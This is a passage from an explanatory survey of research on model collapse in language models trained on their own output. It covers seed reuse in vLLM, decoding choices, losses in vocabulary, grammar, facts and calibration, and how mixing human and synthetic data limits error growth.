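Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found one of them in the software that produces the text. A program's seed determines its sequence of random numbers, and researchers often fix the seed so others can reproduce their results. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, if a batch of prompts shares a single seeded setting, every prompt gets the same sequence of random numbers.

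To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and outputs the token with the highest result. A token that gets a very small number is therefore likely to be chosen. If the texts share a seed, that token gets the same small number at the same position in every text, whatever the texts are about. In one model, the word "in" appeared at a certain position in 262 of 800 texts, when its usual frequency would predict about five. Each text looks like a fair random sample on its own, so nobody would notice the problem without comparing texts.

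If the next generation uses the same seed, the same tokens get small numbers again. Fine-tuning has already made those tokens more probable, so they are chosen in more texts, and the next round of fine-tuning makes them more probable still. The title refers to soldiers who brought down a suspension bridge near Manchester in 1831 by marching across it in step.

Liu and Han tested eight language models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. At each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia articles. A filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique, counting each different sequence once. A score near 1 means almost no repetition. For two of the models, they compared four ways of setting the seed:

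| Seeds | Shared across the batch? | Reused in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B, start → generation 3 | StableLM-3B, start → generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed for everything | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A fixed seed for each prompt position | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A new seed for every text | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

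The rapid loss occurred only when the seed was both shared and reused. With one seed for everything, the diversity scores of seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations. With a new seed for every text, all seven scored 0.98 or above at generation 3. The eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little diversity either way. The researchers tested three models with a second starting seed and found the same contrast.

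A phrase can spread quickly through the loop. "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions", which was not in any of the prompts, appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, then in 577, and by generation 3 in all 800. When Liu and Han gave the generation-3 model a separate seed for each text, its diversity score recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. Much of the repetition therefore came from texts sharing random numbers, but the model had also learned some of it.

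Using a new shared seed for each generation slowed the loss but didn't fully prevent it. In two of the three eight-generation chains, a single phrase eventually appeared in 15% of the texts in one chain and 30% in the other. Lowering the temperature setting below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, reusing a seed made almost no difference over six generations, and diversity fell slowly either way.

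Some models in these tests failed rapidly even without reused seeds. With a new seed for every text, five of the eight models changed slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors would predict, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. Granite-3.3-2B produced a jumble of words and then strings of brackets and punctuation. By generation 3, 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. The diversity score stayed close to 1 because the nonsense differed from text to text. Liu and Han did not test whether their training method or choice of prompts was responsible for the rapid failures.

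Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in data from a published experiment with Google's larger Gemma-2-27B model. The experiment's code sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded setting, and in one of the released datasets, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. It is unknown how much this affected the results. Liu and Han's evidence that a reused seed can cause rapid collapse is strong, although most of their comparisons rest on one chain per setting. They did not check which other published collapses reused a seed, so their work does not show how often this has happened elsewhere.

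### Whether this explains the *Nature* result

Reusing random numbers probably does not bear directly on the *Nature* experiment, which generated text by beam search, a method that makes no random draws. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) classes beam search as deterministic, meaning that the same model and prompt always give the same output. The random seeds that Shumailov and colleagues varied between runs affected training, not text generation.

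Beam search can still cause a similar loop, because it favours the same kinds of words at every generation. Always picking the most likely token would remove every alternative in a single generation, whereas random draws could take hundreds. Beam search behaves less simply because it scores whole sequences, but it has the same bias towards likely text.

Some of the repetition appears before any recursive training. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that beam search produced generic, repetitive text even with GPT-2 Large, then a leading model, which had not trained on its own output.

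The most direct evidence comes from *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), which compared several decoding rules over nine generations of models trained only on synthetic text. Five-way beam search and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, caused the worst collapse. With both, the models got worse quickly at first and then levelled off, perhaps because the text had little variety left to lose. With random sampling, they got worse at a roughly steady rate.

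Random sampling did not always protect diversity, though. In the same study, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text after recursive training, and diversity fell by 70% in both models tested. The effect of this temperature can compound over generations. If a model is choosing between two words and one has a 1% chance, a temperature of 0.9 lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If each new model learned the resulting text perfectly, the word would appear only about once in 140,000 times after nine generations. This loss would occur even without sampling error, so more data would not prevent it.

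Beam search therefore probably caused much of the rapid loss in the *Nature* experiment, although its exact share is unknown. The speed of that collapse is also a poor guide to what would happen with text from current chatbots, because developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. One common replacement, top-p sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a limit, often 90% to 95%. It still leaves out the least likely tokens at every step, but this doesn't necessarily cause a rapid collapse. Liu and Han used top-p sampling with a 95% limit throughout, and with separate seeds, five of their eight models changed only slowly.

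## What a degraded model loses

Most of the evidence so far comes from perplexity on human text and from counts of repeated phrases. Neither tests whether a model's statements have become less true, which is what most people would take "losing touch with reality" to mean. The phrase could refer to a loss of variety, grammatical structure, coherence, factual accuracy or well-founded confidence. A model can lose one of these and keep the others, and two tests of the same text can give opposite results. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say that research on collapse is so fragmented partly because studies measure it differently.

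### Variety

A text can be varied because it contains many different words (richness) or because it uses its words about equally often (evenness). In a 100-word text that uses "the" 50 times and 50 other words once each, two words picked at random have just over a 25% chance of matching. A 100-word text that uses 25 words four times each is less rich, with 25 different words instead of 51, but it is more even, and the chance of a match is only 4%.

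Training a model on its own output can reduce the number of different words it uses while making its use of them more even. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, at several temperatures, and tested every model with the same decoding rule. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, a 13,000-word sample from generation 9 had 24% fewer different words than one from generation 0. But the chance that two randomly chosen words matched fell by almost half, so the model had become more diverse by the measure that worked well for the simple word list.

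Most of that change came from common function words. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, which is hardly an improvement in English prose. Longer samples, of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, show how the results depend on temperature:

| Training temperature | Number of different words | Chance that two words match | Perplexity on a held-out novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | 2.8 times | 11.6 times |
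| 0.9 | −87% | 1.9 times | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | 0.52 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | 0.03 times | 8.1 times |
| 1.5 | +248% | 0.007 times | 110 times |

Between generation 0 and generation 9, perplexity got worse at every temperature, while both kinds of diversity fell at low temperatures and rose at high ones. At a temperature of 1.5, generation 9 used more than three times as many different words as generation 0, but its perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion* was 110 times as high.

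The loss of rare words was only visible in longer samples. In samples of up to 1,000 words, generation 9 at temperature 1 had more distinct words than generation 0, probably because fewer repetitions of "the" left room for other words.

A smaller vocabulary doesn't prove that a model has degraded. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, the model's vocabulary shrank by about a third while its perplexity improved by 40%. The vocabulary probably shrank because the training text was a handful of literary works, which use a narrower range of words than the web.

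### Grammar

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Ming Liu (2026; not the Liu who co-wrote *Break Step*) tracked 17 features of grammar and style in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These features show what kinds of sentences a model still writes, which word counts cannot. Each model trained on its own output ten times, with 3,000 texts per generation and no human data.

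In GPT-2, the smallest model, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency. Hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44% and dashes by 29%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Yet the text scored higher on standard measures of complexity. Words got longer, sentences had more grammatical layers, and the number of different words in a 100-word stretch rose from 89 to 98. Srivastava found the same rise in word variety over short stretches in a model whose total vocabulary had shrunk by 43%.

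Part of this conflict may come from using different units. Liu counted subordinate clauses per sentence for the complexity score, but counted the 17 features per token. If sentences get longer, clauses per sentence can increase while clauses per token decrease.

Liu argues that a feature's decline depends mainly on its "structural depth", the number of nested grammatical relations it needs, and much less on how rare it is. A writer can put "however" almost anywhere in a sentence, but a passive needs both a form of "be" and a participle. Across the five models, structural depth had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for frequency. In GPT-2 alone the correlation for depth was 0.37, which could be chance with only 17 features.

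Sampling error is too small to explain the losses in GPT-2. The model wrote roughly 4,000 passives per generation, and chance would typically change that count by less than 2% in one generation and about 5% over ten. A fall of more than half requires an error that makes the same constructions rarer each generation.

In Liu's paper, surface markers consistently increased relative to deeper structures, but the subtitle's claim that "deep syntax dies" is too strong for the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest, the features in the second-deepest group fell by only 3% on average and the subjunctive rose by 4%, while surface markers more than quadrupled. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became more common.

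Even that increase depends on the decoding settings. Liu's main runs used a temperature of 0.9 and a mild penalty on repeated words. In a shorter test with plain random sampling, surface markers declined by about 11% and the second-deepest group by 27%. Srivastava found that a penalty of the same strength could turn a fall in evenness into a rise. Liu's prompts probably also steered the models towards essays and away from questions, because they were all openings of statements.

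A control run supports the general pattern. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, depth no longer predicted which features declined. Individual features still drifted, by up to about 5% per generation. Over ten generations that would add up to nearly 60%, more than the rise in hedges, so the control is weaker evidence about any single feature than about the overall pattern.

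### Coherence and facts

A model may start getting facts wrong well before its text stops making sense. Keisha, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025) using Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. In each generation, the model continued short passages from Wikipedia, and the next model trained on a dataset in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the items were synthetic. They then tested each model on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts, taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam widely used to test language models.

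Trained only on synthetic text, the model soon became incoherent. By generation 8 it was writing "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms", and by generation 15 it produced fragments and broken symbols. The output in the *Nature* paper similarly drifted into jackrabbits, but it still consisted of recognisable words.

With 25% or 50% synthetic text, the model kept answering in the requested form but got more answers wrong. Keisha and colleagues call this stage "knowledge collapse". *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the term differently, for a continuous narrowing of ideas.

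One question about a historical passage was what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. The original model correctly chose the expansion of Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the run with 25% synthetic text, generation 6 chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. A user could not have told from the model's wording or confidence that anything had changed.

The example is weaker than it looks. The model could find the answer in the passage, so the question tests reading as well as memory. All three runs should start from the same unmodified model, but in the published answers for the fully synthetic run, that model already gives the wrong answer.

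A more serious problem is that every condition included synthetic text. Training on Wikipedia passages, even human-written ones, might make any model worse at answering exam questions. Accuracy fell sooner when the synthetic share was larger, which suggests that synthetic text contributed, but measuring how much would require a run on human text alone.

These losses are hard to measure because automatic scores can miss them. Perplexity mainly reflects fluency, so *ForTIFAI* (2025), a paper on preventing collapse, introduces a test of retained facts, with five questions on each paragraph of the training text. Incoherent text can also get misleadingly high scores. Keisha and colleagues used a program that estimates whether an answer follows from the correct one. Its scores rose late in the fully synthetic run because long stretches of gibberish shared words with the correct answers.

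### Confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Discrimination is a separate property, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers, for five rounds. They tested it before and after on 600 other questions from a version of MMLU. Accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and overall discrimination was nearly the same too. The model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time at the start and 70% at the end.

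The original model was already badly overconfident, and its average confidence of 96% left little room for an increase. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same rescaling to the final model. The final model's average confidence was then 4.9 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

Among the 120 questions on which the model was most confident, mistakes also rose, from 16 to about 24. This matters because people are most likely to accept those answers without checking.

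A model can train on its own output without becoming overconfident. If the training text is an exact random sample of what the model would write, the increases and decreases in each probability cancel out on average. For the same reason, the rare surname in the simple word list keeps the same expected probability. Sumit and colleagues found that two common design choices made the model more certain. Most of the increase came from training on each answer twice, as their standard method did, and the rest came from top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the model's certainty about its own text stayed flat over five rounds.

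Rescaling the model's confidence after each round corrected most of the overconfidence and didn't require knowing the correct answers. When the researchers instead replaced half of the model's own answers with reference answers from the trivia datasets, the final model was underconfident by 19 percentage points and no more accurate than before.

### Why two studies disagree about knowledge

Keisha and colleagues found that factual accuracy fell, while Sumit and colleagues found accuracy almost unchanged. Both used small models and similar exam questions, so their results seem to conflict.

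The most likely explanation is the difference in training text. Sumit and colleagues' model was trained to answer the same human-written questions in every round. The Gemma model was trained to continue encyclopaedia articles, so it may have lost some of its ability to answer questions in the expected way. Gemma was also trained for up to fifteen rounds, compared with five for the other model, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the fully synthetic Gemma run was already incoherent by generation 4.

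Keisha and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the prompt format. They asked a model trained on 50% synthetic text the same US history questions in three formats. Over ten generations, average accuracy was 72% when the prompt asked for a short answer, 58% in the usual multiple-choice format, and 41% when three solved examples came first. If the model had simply lost the facts, rewording the prompt should not have recovered so many correct answers.

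Another of the paper's examples asks what *mudras* in Buddhist art are also called. The correct choice was "hand gestures". The model chose "religious clothing" in generation 2, the correct answer in generations 4, 6 and 8, and "religious clothing" again in generation 10, so it cannot have permanently lost the fact when it made the first mistake.

Scoring may also explain some of the difference. Sumit and colleagues corrected for any general preference for a particular letter, so a model that drifted towards answering "C" would not lose marks for that alone. Keisha and colleagues treated a growing preference for one option as a symptom of decline.

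*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses "collapse" differently, for the point at which a model gives in to a user who insists on a false claim, but its definition of factual accessibility is useful here. It defines the term as producing an accepted answer to a specified question, under specified conditions and with a specified grading rule. By this definition, Keisha and colleagues showed that facts became less accessible, and Sumit and colleagues showed that a different kind of training left them about as accessible as before. Neither study shows that facts disappeared from the model.

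Neither separates common facts from rare ones, although theory predicts that models lose the rare ones first. A model could forget many obscure facts and still score nearly as well on a general exam. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes the related objection that overall accuracy is too coarse to guide the choice of synthetic data.

### Three models and one question

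Suppose a developer asks each of three models a hundred times to name a tree native to Britain. Most people asked the same question say oak, but some say ash, birch or rowan.

The first model outputs "oak" every time, with complete confidence. The second outputs five foreign trees, such as the baobab and the coconut palm, 20 times each, with 90% confidence in every answer. The third outputs a natural mix of trees and is right 90 times out of 100, as an earlier version was, but it now reports 99% confidence every time.

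| Measure | Always "oak" | Varied but false | Right but overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different answers | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Accuracy | Not flagged (100%) | Flagged (0%) | Not flagged (90%) |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | Not flagged | Flagged (90 points too high) | Flagged (9 points too high) |
| Perplexity on people's answers | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
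| Check for gibberish | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

No single measure detects all three. Perplexity detects the first two but does not distinguish between them, because a model that never outputs "ash" predicts human answers badly whether or not its own answers are true.

The example also shows why researchers must ask about a model's confidence separately from how often it gives an answer. A model that outputs "oak" 60% of the time may be reproducing how often people say it, and could still be certain that the oak is a British tree. The two are easier to compare when a question has only one right answer, as in the exams that Sumit and colleagues used.

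The first model has clearly collapsed by the *Nature* paper's definition, although all its output is true. The third has not collapsed if its text still matches human writing, but someone who relies on its answers may be worse off than someone who hears "oak" every time.

### Similar failures with other causes

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Even a model trained only on human text can hallucinate. According to *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023), models may lack knowledge of a subject, fail to recall details that were rare in their training data, or draw wrong conclusions from the information they have. The first model in the *Nature* experiment made factual errors about churches, although it had not been trained on synthetic text. One false answer is not evidence of collapse, but collapse could make hallucination more common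 by making rare facts even rarer in the training data.

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task damages a model's performance on an older one. Human data can cause this as easily as synthetic data. Keisha and colleagues say knowledge collapse differs because it happens within one domain. Their experiment makes this distinction less clear, because they trained the model on Wikipedia passages and then tested it on an exam. The best way to separate the two effects is to train a second model on the same amount of human text, as Liu did.

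Model collapse results from ordinary sampling and training, and nobody chooses which errors will spread. In data poisoning, by contrast, someone deliberately plants harmful examples in the training data, for instance to make a model recommend a certain product.

The sameness of current chatbots is the hardest effect to separate from collapse. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each prompt eight times. The models answered "oak" to the tree prompt 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

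Parikh compared 20 of the categories with the first answers that American students had given in an older study. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students had said "oak". The models also rarely gave some common human answers. For example, 14% of the students named an orange when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 answers from the models did.

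Missing alternatives are what early collapse would look like, but one model can develop this pattern without any chain of generations. People often blame preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Parikh found a larger effect one step earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example questions and answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage, these are the shares of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models:

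| Stage | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| After pre-training | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After preference training | 58% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 57% |

In another open model, Tülu 3 8B, the share rose from 5% to 22% with supervised fine-tuning and then fell slightly. Each rise is partly due to the model learning to answer questions at all. Pre-trained models already tended to rank the popular answer above its main rivals, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen an existing preference.

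The two effects may overlap, because developers often use model-written examples for fine-tuning. In OLMo's fine-tuning data, a made-up tool for choosing random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this only as a correlation, and DeepSeek v3.2 is a counterexample. It has model-written reasoning in its training history but was the third most unusual model in the census. A lack of variety in today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they are collapsing. Stronger evidence would be a loss that grows over generations and exceeds the loss in models trained on human data.

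### Unusual ideas

Experiments have shown that models trained on their own output lose rare text. The summary on Wykop treats this as a loss of unusual ideas, a claim that needs separate evidence.

An original idea can be expressed entirely in common words, and unusual text can be nonsense. Srivastava's model at temperature 1.5 wrote very unusual text, but its perplexity suggests that little of it made sense. None of the four experiments on vocabulary, grammar, facts and confidence included human judgments of whether a model's ideas were original.

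The census comes closer to the question because it counts choices instead of features of wording. In an earlier version, Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Current models can be predictable even when asked for something unusual. But these were ordinary models with different training histories, and Parikh did not test whether training on synthetic data had made them predictable.

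A direct test would give successive generations of the model a creative task, such as finding new uses for a brick. People who did not know which model had written each answer would rate it for originality and usefulness, and the researchers would compare the ratings with those of a model trained on the same amount of human text. The usefulness rating is essential because the model at temperature 1.5 might well come first on originality alone.

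## Replacing human data or adding to it

The warning's third premise, that synthetic data replaces human data, is false if taken literally. A company that trains a new model still has the text it collected for the last one, and older human writing stays on the web when a new chatbot comes out. But the premise could still be roughly right if a shrinking share of human data gave little protection against degradation, so researchers have compared several ways of combining human and synthetic data.

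Researchers have tested replacement, in which each model trains only on the newest synthetic data, and accumulation, in which nothing is discarded. They have also tested accumulation under a fixed training budget, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of constant size.

Suppose the first model trains on 1,000 human texts, and each model generates 1,000 synthetic ones. Under replacement, the tenth model trains on 1,000 synthetic texts and no human ones. Under accumulation, it trains on 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are human. If accumulation is limited to a fixed budget of 1,000 texts drawn from those 10,000, the human share is still about a tenth, but that amounts to only about 100 texts.

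### How the errors add up

The main reply to the early work on collapse is the 2024 paper *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by a team led by Matthias Gerstgrasser and Rylan Schaeffer. Its mathematical argument uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house's price from its floor area and age.

The first model learns its weights from T real examples with d inputs each. The prices include random noise with variance σ², so the weights are slightly wrong. When the model predicts prices for new houses, its expected squared error, not counting the noise in those prices, is σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 10 inputs and 111 examples, that is a tenth of the noise variance. To make synthetic data, the model predicts prices for the original houses, and the researchers add fresh noise.

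Suppose the true value of one weight is w and the first model learns w + e₁, where e₁ is an error. Under replacement, the second model learns from data based on w + e₁ and adds its own error, so it gets w + e₁ + e₂. The third gets w + e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. These errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up. After n generations, the expected squared error is n times that of the first model, as Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved.

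Under accumulation, the second model trains on two batches of equal size. The human batch alone would give w + e₁ and the synthetic batch alone w + e₁ + e₂, so together they give the average, w + e₁ + e₂/2. The third model averages three batches and gets w + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Each new error gets a smaller weight because the newest batch is a smaller share of the data. The expected squared error is therefore the first model's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

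After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and about 1.55 times if it is added to the earlier data. In the example with 10 inputs, the first model's error is a tenth of the noise variance. By the tenth generation, the error equals the noise variance when data is replaced and is less than a sixth of it when data accumulates.

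Part of this advantage comes from having more data. To separate this from the effect of keeping human data, the researchers also considered a case with no human data after the first generation, in which each synthetic dataset is as large as the accumulated one would be. The error is then multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 2.93 after ten generations. This sum has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, taking more than 12,000 generations to reach 10.

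Accumulating data limits the damage but doesn't repair it. The first error, e₁, stays in every later model at full strength, because both the human data and everything derived from it contain that error. The tenth model has ten times as much data as the first, but its error is still larger. If all of that data had been human, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first model's, so the tenth model's error is about 15 times as large as it would have been with human data alone.

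### Language models trained both ways

Gerstgrasser's team then trained small language models from scratch in each generation, which Shumailov and colleagues had not done. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so the collection only stood in for human data. Each model produced a synthetic collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on everything so far. Converted from the losses in the paper, the perplexities on held-out stories were:

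| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

Replacing the original stories with synthetic text made every model worse, and by generation 8 the largest was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". Every model improved slightly when the synthetic text was added to the original stories instead. Keeping those stories mattered as well as having more text. When GPT-2 trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones, its perplexity still rose to 8.8 by generation 4.

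Each model went through its data only once, so adding synthetic stories also meant more training, and the improvement under accumulation does not show that those stories were as good as the originals. In a separate test with a fifth of the stories, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 12.9 after one pass. Adding three batches of synthetic stories lowered this to 9.8 by the fourth generation, but training the first-generation model on the original stories for three passes lowered it to 7.3. At this scale, repeating the original data seems to have helped more than adding synthetic data.

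The results for other kinds of model were more mixed. In a model that predicts the shapes of molecules, the error stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. In a model that generates pictures of faces, the error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. The final model could still reproduce glasses and hats when given a photograph that included them, but it had nearly stopped generating them on its own. This looks a lot like early collapse, even though the average error rose only slowly.

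### When each model sees only part of the data

Full accumulation requires each model to train on more data than the one before. Developers have mostly done this so far, but synthetic text could grow faster than their computing budgets. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested training under a fixed computing budget. Six of the paper's seven authors had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so it is more an extension of the earlier result than an independent confirmation.

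The researchers compared the regimes in five settings, including bell curves, linear regression, language models trained on TinyStories, and fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models. With a fixed budget, error on real data was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, whereas under replacement it usually kept growing.

The regression argument suggests why the error might level off. A model trained on a small sample adds a larger error than one trained on all the data. But its output is only one batch in a growing pool, and each new batch changes the pool less than the last. This reasoning assumes that errors are random. If every model left out the same rare words, the pool would gradually fill with text that lacks them.

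Kazdan and colleagues also proved that the expected variance of a single bell curve levels off under full accumulation. In the earlier example of adult heights, with 100 heights per generation, it levels off at about 98.4% of the original, and the mean typically ends up a little over 1 cm from where it started. Under replacement, a typical chain in the same example had lost almost two-thirds of its variance after 100 generations.

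In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the amount of human data or its share of the training data matters more. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and responses, and synthetic responses from a model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2. Both the amount and the share had an effect, but the amount explained more of the variation in results. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones improved the model. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. Some models trained only on real data outperformed models trained on ten times as much real data mixed with synthetic data.

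Keeping human data in the training set prevents errors from growing uncontrollably in these experiments, but a developer with plenty of human data may do better by leaving the synthetic data out.

### Limits of accumulation

Adding model output to the training data can do more harm when the decoding temperature is lower. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, on three novels and let it add its own output to the training data. At a temperature of 1, its loss rose by only about 0.0001 per generation, which independently supports the claim that accumulation can be nearly harmless. At 0.7, the loss rose by 0.0087 per generation, about 90 times as fast. If those rates held for 100 generations, perplexity would rise by about 1% at a temperature of 1 and to about 2.4 times its starting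 value at 0.7.

The researchers found the same problem in a much simpler system with ten states, where the model only had to learn how likely each state was to follow another. They kept all earlier data and ran the loop for 5,000 generations at a temperature of 0.7, but the transitions became steadily more predictable. The bias from the low temperature keeps compounding, while the original data becomes a tiny fraction of the total.

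Benati and colleagues write that earlier analyses of accumulation had only used a temperature of 1, but Gerstgrasser's team also tried 0.3. After four generations at that temperature, GPT-2's perplexity was 5.8 under accumulation and 337 under replacement. The two results are compatible, because a loss that rises by 0.0087 per generation would be barely noticeable after four generations. Keeping the original data seems to help greatly at low temperatures, but four generations are too few to show that the model has stopped drifting.

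A second limit is that the regression proof assumes every generation adds the same amount of synthetic data. In an earlier experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as all the existing data combined. At that rate, the original data would make up less than half a percent of the total after five rounds. It is unclear whether this rapid growth or some other feature of the experiment caused the collapse.

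These studies are also pessimistic in that, like the *Nature* experiment, they add no new human data after the first generation. They don't remove bad text either.

### When more data stops helping

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) raises the most serious objection to the idea that mixing human and model-generated data solves the problem. It shifts the question from whether errors grow over the generations to whether a model trained on a mixture keeps improving as its dataset gets larger. Developers have relied on such improvement for years, and the regular pattern it follows is known as a scaling law.

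The analysis again uses regression. Some of the examples follow the true rule and the rest follow a slightly different one, which represents the mistakes in synthetic data. The share of synthetic examples, p, stays the same as the dataset grows, and so does the average squared difference between the two rules, c². The model treats both kinds of example alike. With n examples in total and many examples per input, its expected squared error is approximately

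σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second doesn't depend on n. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and a tenth of the data is synthetic. With 100 examples per input, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000 examples per input, the first falls to 0.0001 and the second is still 0.01, so a hundred times as much data only roughly halves the error, whereas the same increase with human data alone would have cut it to a hundredth.

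This is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by strong model collapse. In an October 2024 version of the abstract, they said that as little as 1% of synthetic data could cause it, and in the published version they lowered this to 1 in 1,000. With a share of 1 in 1,000 and the other values as before, the second term is only one millionth, and it would not match the first term until there were a million examples per input. The figure is correct in that such a small share does eventually stop progress, but the error may by then be too low for anyone to notice.

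The argument depends mainly on the assumption that c² stays fixed. If better models write text that is closer to human writing, c² and the limit on progress will both fall over time. If the models all share a persistent bias, such as a decoding rule that removes unlikely words, c² may stay roughly the same even as they improve. The assumption about p is more doubtful for carefully prepared data, because developers may be able to recognise and remove some synthetic text.

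The researchers tested the idea with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and another collection of simple stories. They mixed in synthetic stories from a model trained on the same collection, in shares from 0.1% to 100%. Even moderate shares slowed the improvement from adding more data. The researchers expect this to lead eventually to a plateau, or at least to much slower progress, but their experiment does not show a plateau.

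The researchers also trained GPT-2 models of different sizes only on synthetic stories. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. A larger model is therefore not always more resistant to degradation, because with enough data it may learn the mistakes in synthetic text more thoroughly.

More elaborate ways of mixing real and synthetic data can restore the scaling law in theory. The method that Dohmatob and colleagues examined uses the real data to improve the synthetic data over several rounds. It requires a large amount of real data and reliable labels that distinguish it from synthetic data. It also gave worse results than training on the real data alone, so developers seem to have little reason to use it.

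This paper and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* conflict less than their titles suggest. In both analyses, the error stays bounded when human data is present, but it stays higher than the same amount of human data would have given.

### One data point from outside

In May 2026, King's College London announced a result that seemed to make the problem almost trivial. Its researchers and partner institutions in Norway and Italy had found that "as little as one data point" from outside the loop was enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". *Physical Review Letters* published the work, which had appeared as a preprint a year earlier. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied exponential families trained on their own output.

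In an exponential family of probability distributions, each possible outcome has certain features, and the model gives each feature a weight. The probability of an outcome is proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of its features. Coin tosses, bell curves and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls per hour, all have this form. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses weights that make each feature's average under the model equal its average in the data.

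In a closed loop, an average with a limited range therefore drifts at random until it stops changing, as the word frequencies do in the simple word list.

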